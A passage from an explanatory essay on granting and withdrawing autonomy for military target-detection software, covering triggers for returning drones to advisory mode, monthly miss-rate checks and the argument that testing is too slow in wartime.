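A unit can move through the stages faster for some actions than for others. Turning a spare camera towards a suspected truck does almost no harm if the detection is wrong, so a unit could allow that long before it let the software declare a road empty. A strike also needs separate evidence that the target is lawful. Units can also keep a capable machine at an early stage. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but that according to the company's chief executive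 in 2023, an operator still made the final decision to attack.

### When to withdraw permission

Software should lose permission to work alone when the evidence supporting that permission no longer applies. Abraham and colleagues proposed drones that limit their own autonomy. This would help during a flight, but a unit also needs triggers for withdrawing permission that don't depend on the software detecting its own failure.

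| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Weather, terrain or viewing angle outside the tested conditions | Return to advising until tests cover them |
| New model version, camera or video encoder | Run unseen until it passes on recorded and new encounters |
| Four or more misses in a monthly check of 100 known targets | Return to advising and look for the cause |
| Nobody has carried out the monthly check | Return to advising until somebody does |
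| The enemy adopts new camouflage or decoys | Stop relying on empty reports for that type of target |
| Checkers miss more planted errors than the limit | Send them fewer alerts, or add checkers |

The limit of four misses suits a detector that is supposed to miss 1 per cent. A detector that still meets that standard will reach the limit by chance in only about one month in 50. If its miss rate has risen to 10 per cent, it will almost certainly reach the limit in the first month. A rise to 3 per cent would trigger the limit in only about one month in three, so the unit should also add up the results over several months.

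The fourth trigger is included because monitoring is easy to neglect. According to NPR, the Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the group that helps teach its projects about responsible AI, but had filled three of them by February 2026. If permission lapses when nobody does the checks, commanders have a reason to keep employing the people who do them.

### The objection that testing is too slow for war

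Many people responsible for equipping armed forces would find this standard unworkable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the dangers of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force also complained about "slow-moving bureaucracy".

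The objection is serious because seventeen thousand trials could take years, and the enemy would have changed its camouflage by then. Soldiers may die in the meantime because nobody searched a road that imperfect software could have searched. A fair standard would count both the harm from using bad software and the harm from waiting.

Most of the delay is avoidable, however. The first stage can begin on the day the software arrives, and advising can follow as soon as crews show that it helps them. Cukor's point that software improves through use is a good argument for both. A unit fighting in July in one kind of terrain with one sensor needs 299 trials rather than 17,940, and can test for winter later. Forty drones that each passed 20 known launchers a day on missions would record 17,940 encounters in a little over three weeks, though many would involve the same launchers in the same weather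 and would count for less.

Testing can be made both better and faster. In December 2025, the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops would get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds would work against this goal, since the same trials take longer with fewer people. Skipping tests does not guarantee that troops get useful software sooner either, as special operations forces learned from Maven's first version, which they disconnected.

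The objection is strongest when a unit is in danger and has no other way to search. A miss then does more harm, so a commander can act on a less certain detection. If letting a launcher fire would be as bad as striking the wrong vehicle, the required probability that the detection is right falls from 95 per cent to 50. But urgency doesn't make the detection more likely to be right, and an untested detector whose alerts are right one time in twelve would still fall far short of 50 per cent. A commander who uses it anyway should have a waiver that names the person who approved it and expires on a fixed date, and the software's results should go into the next set of trials.
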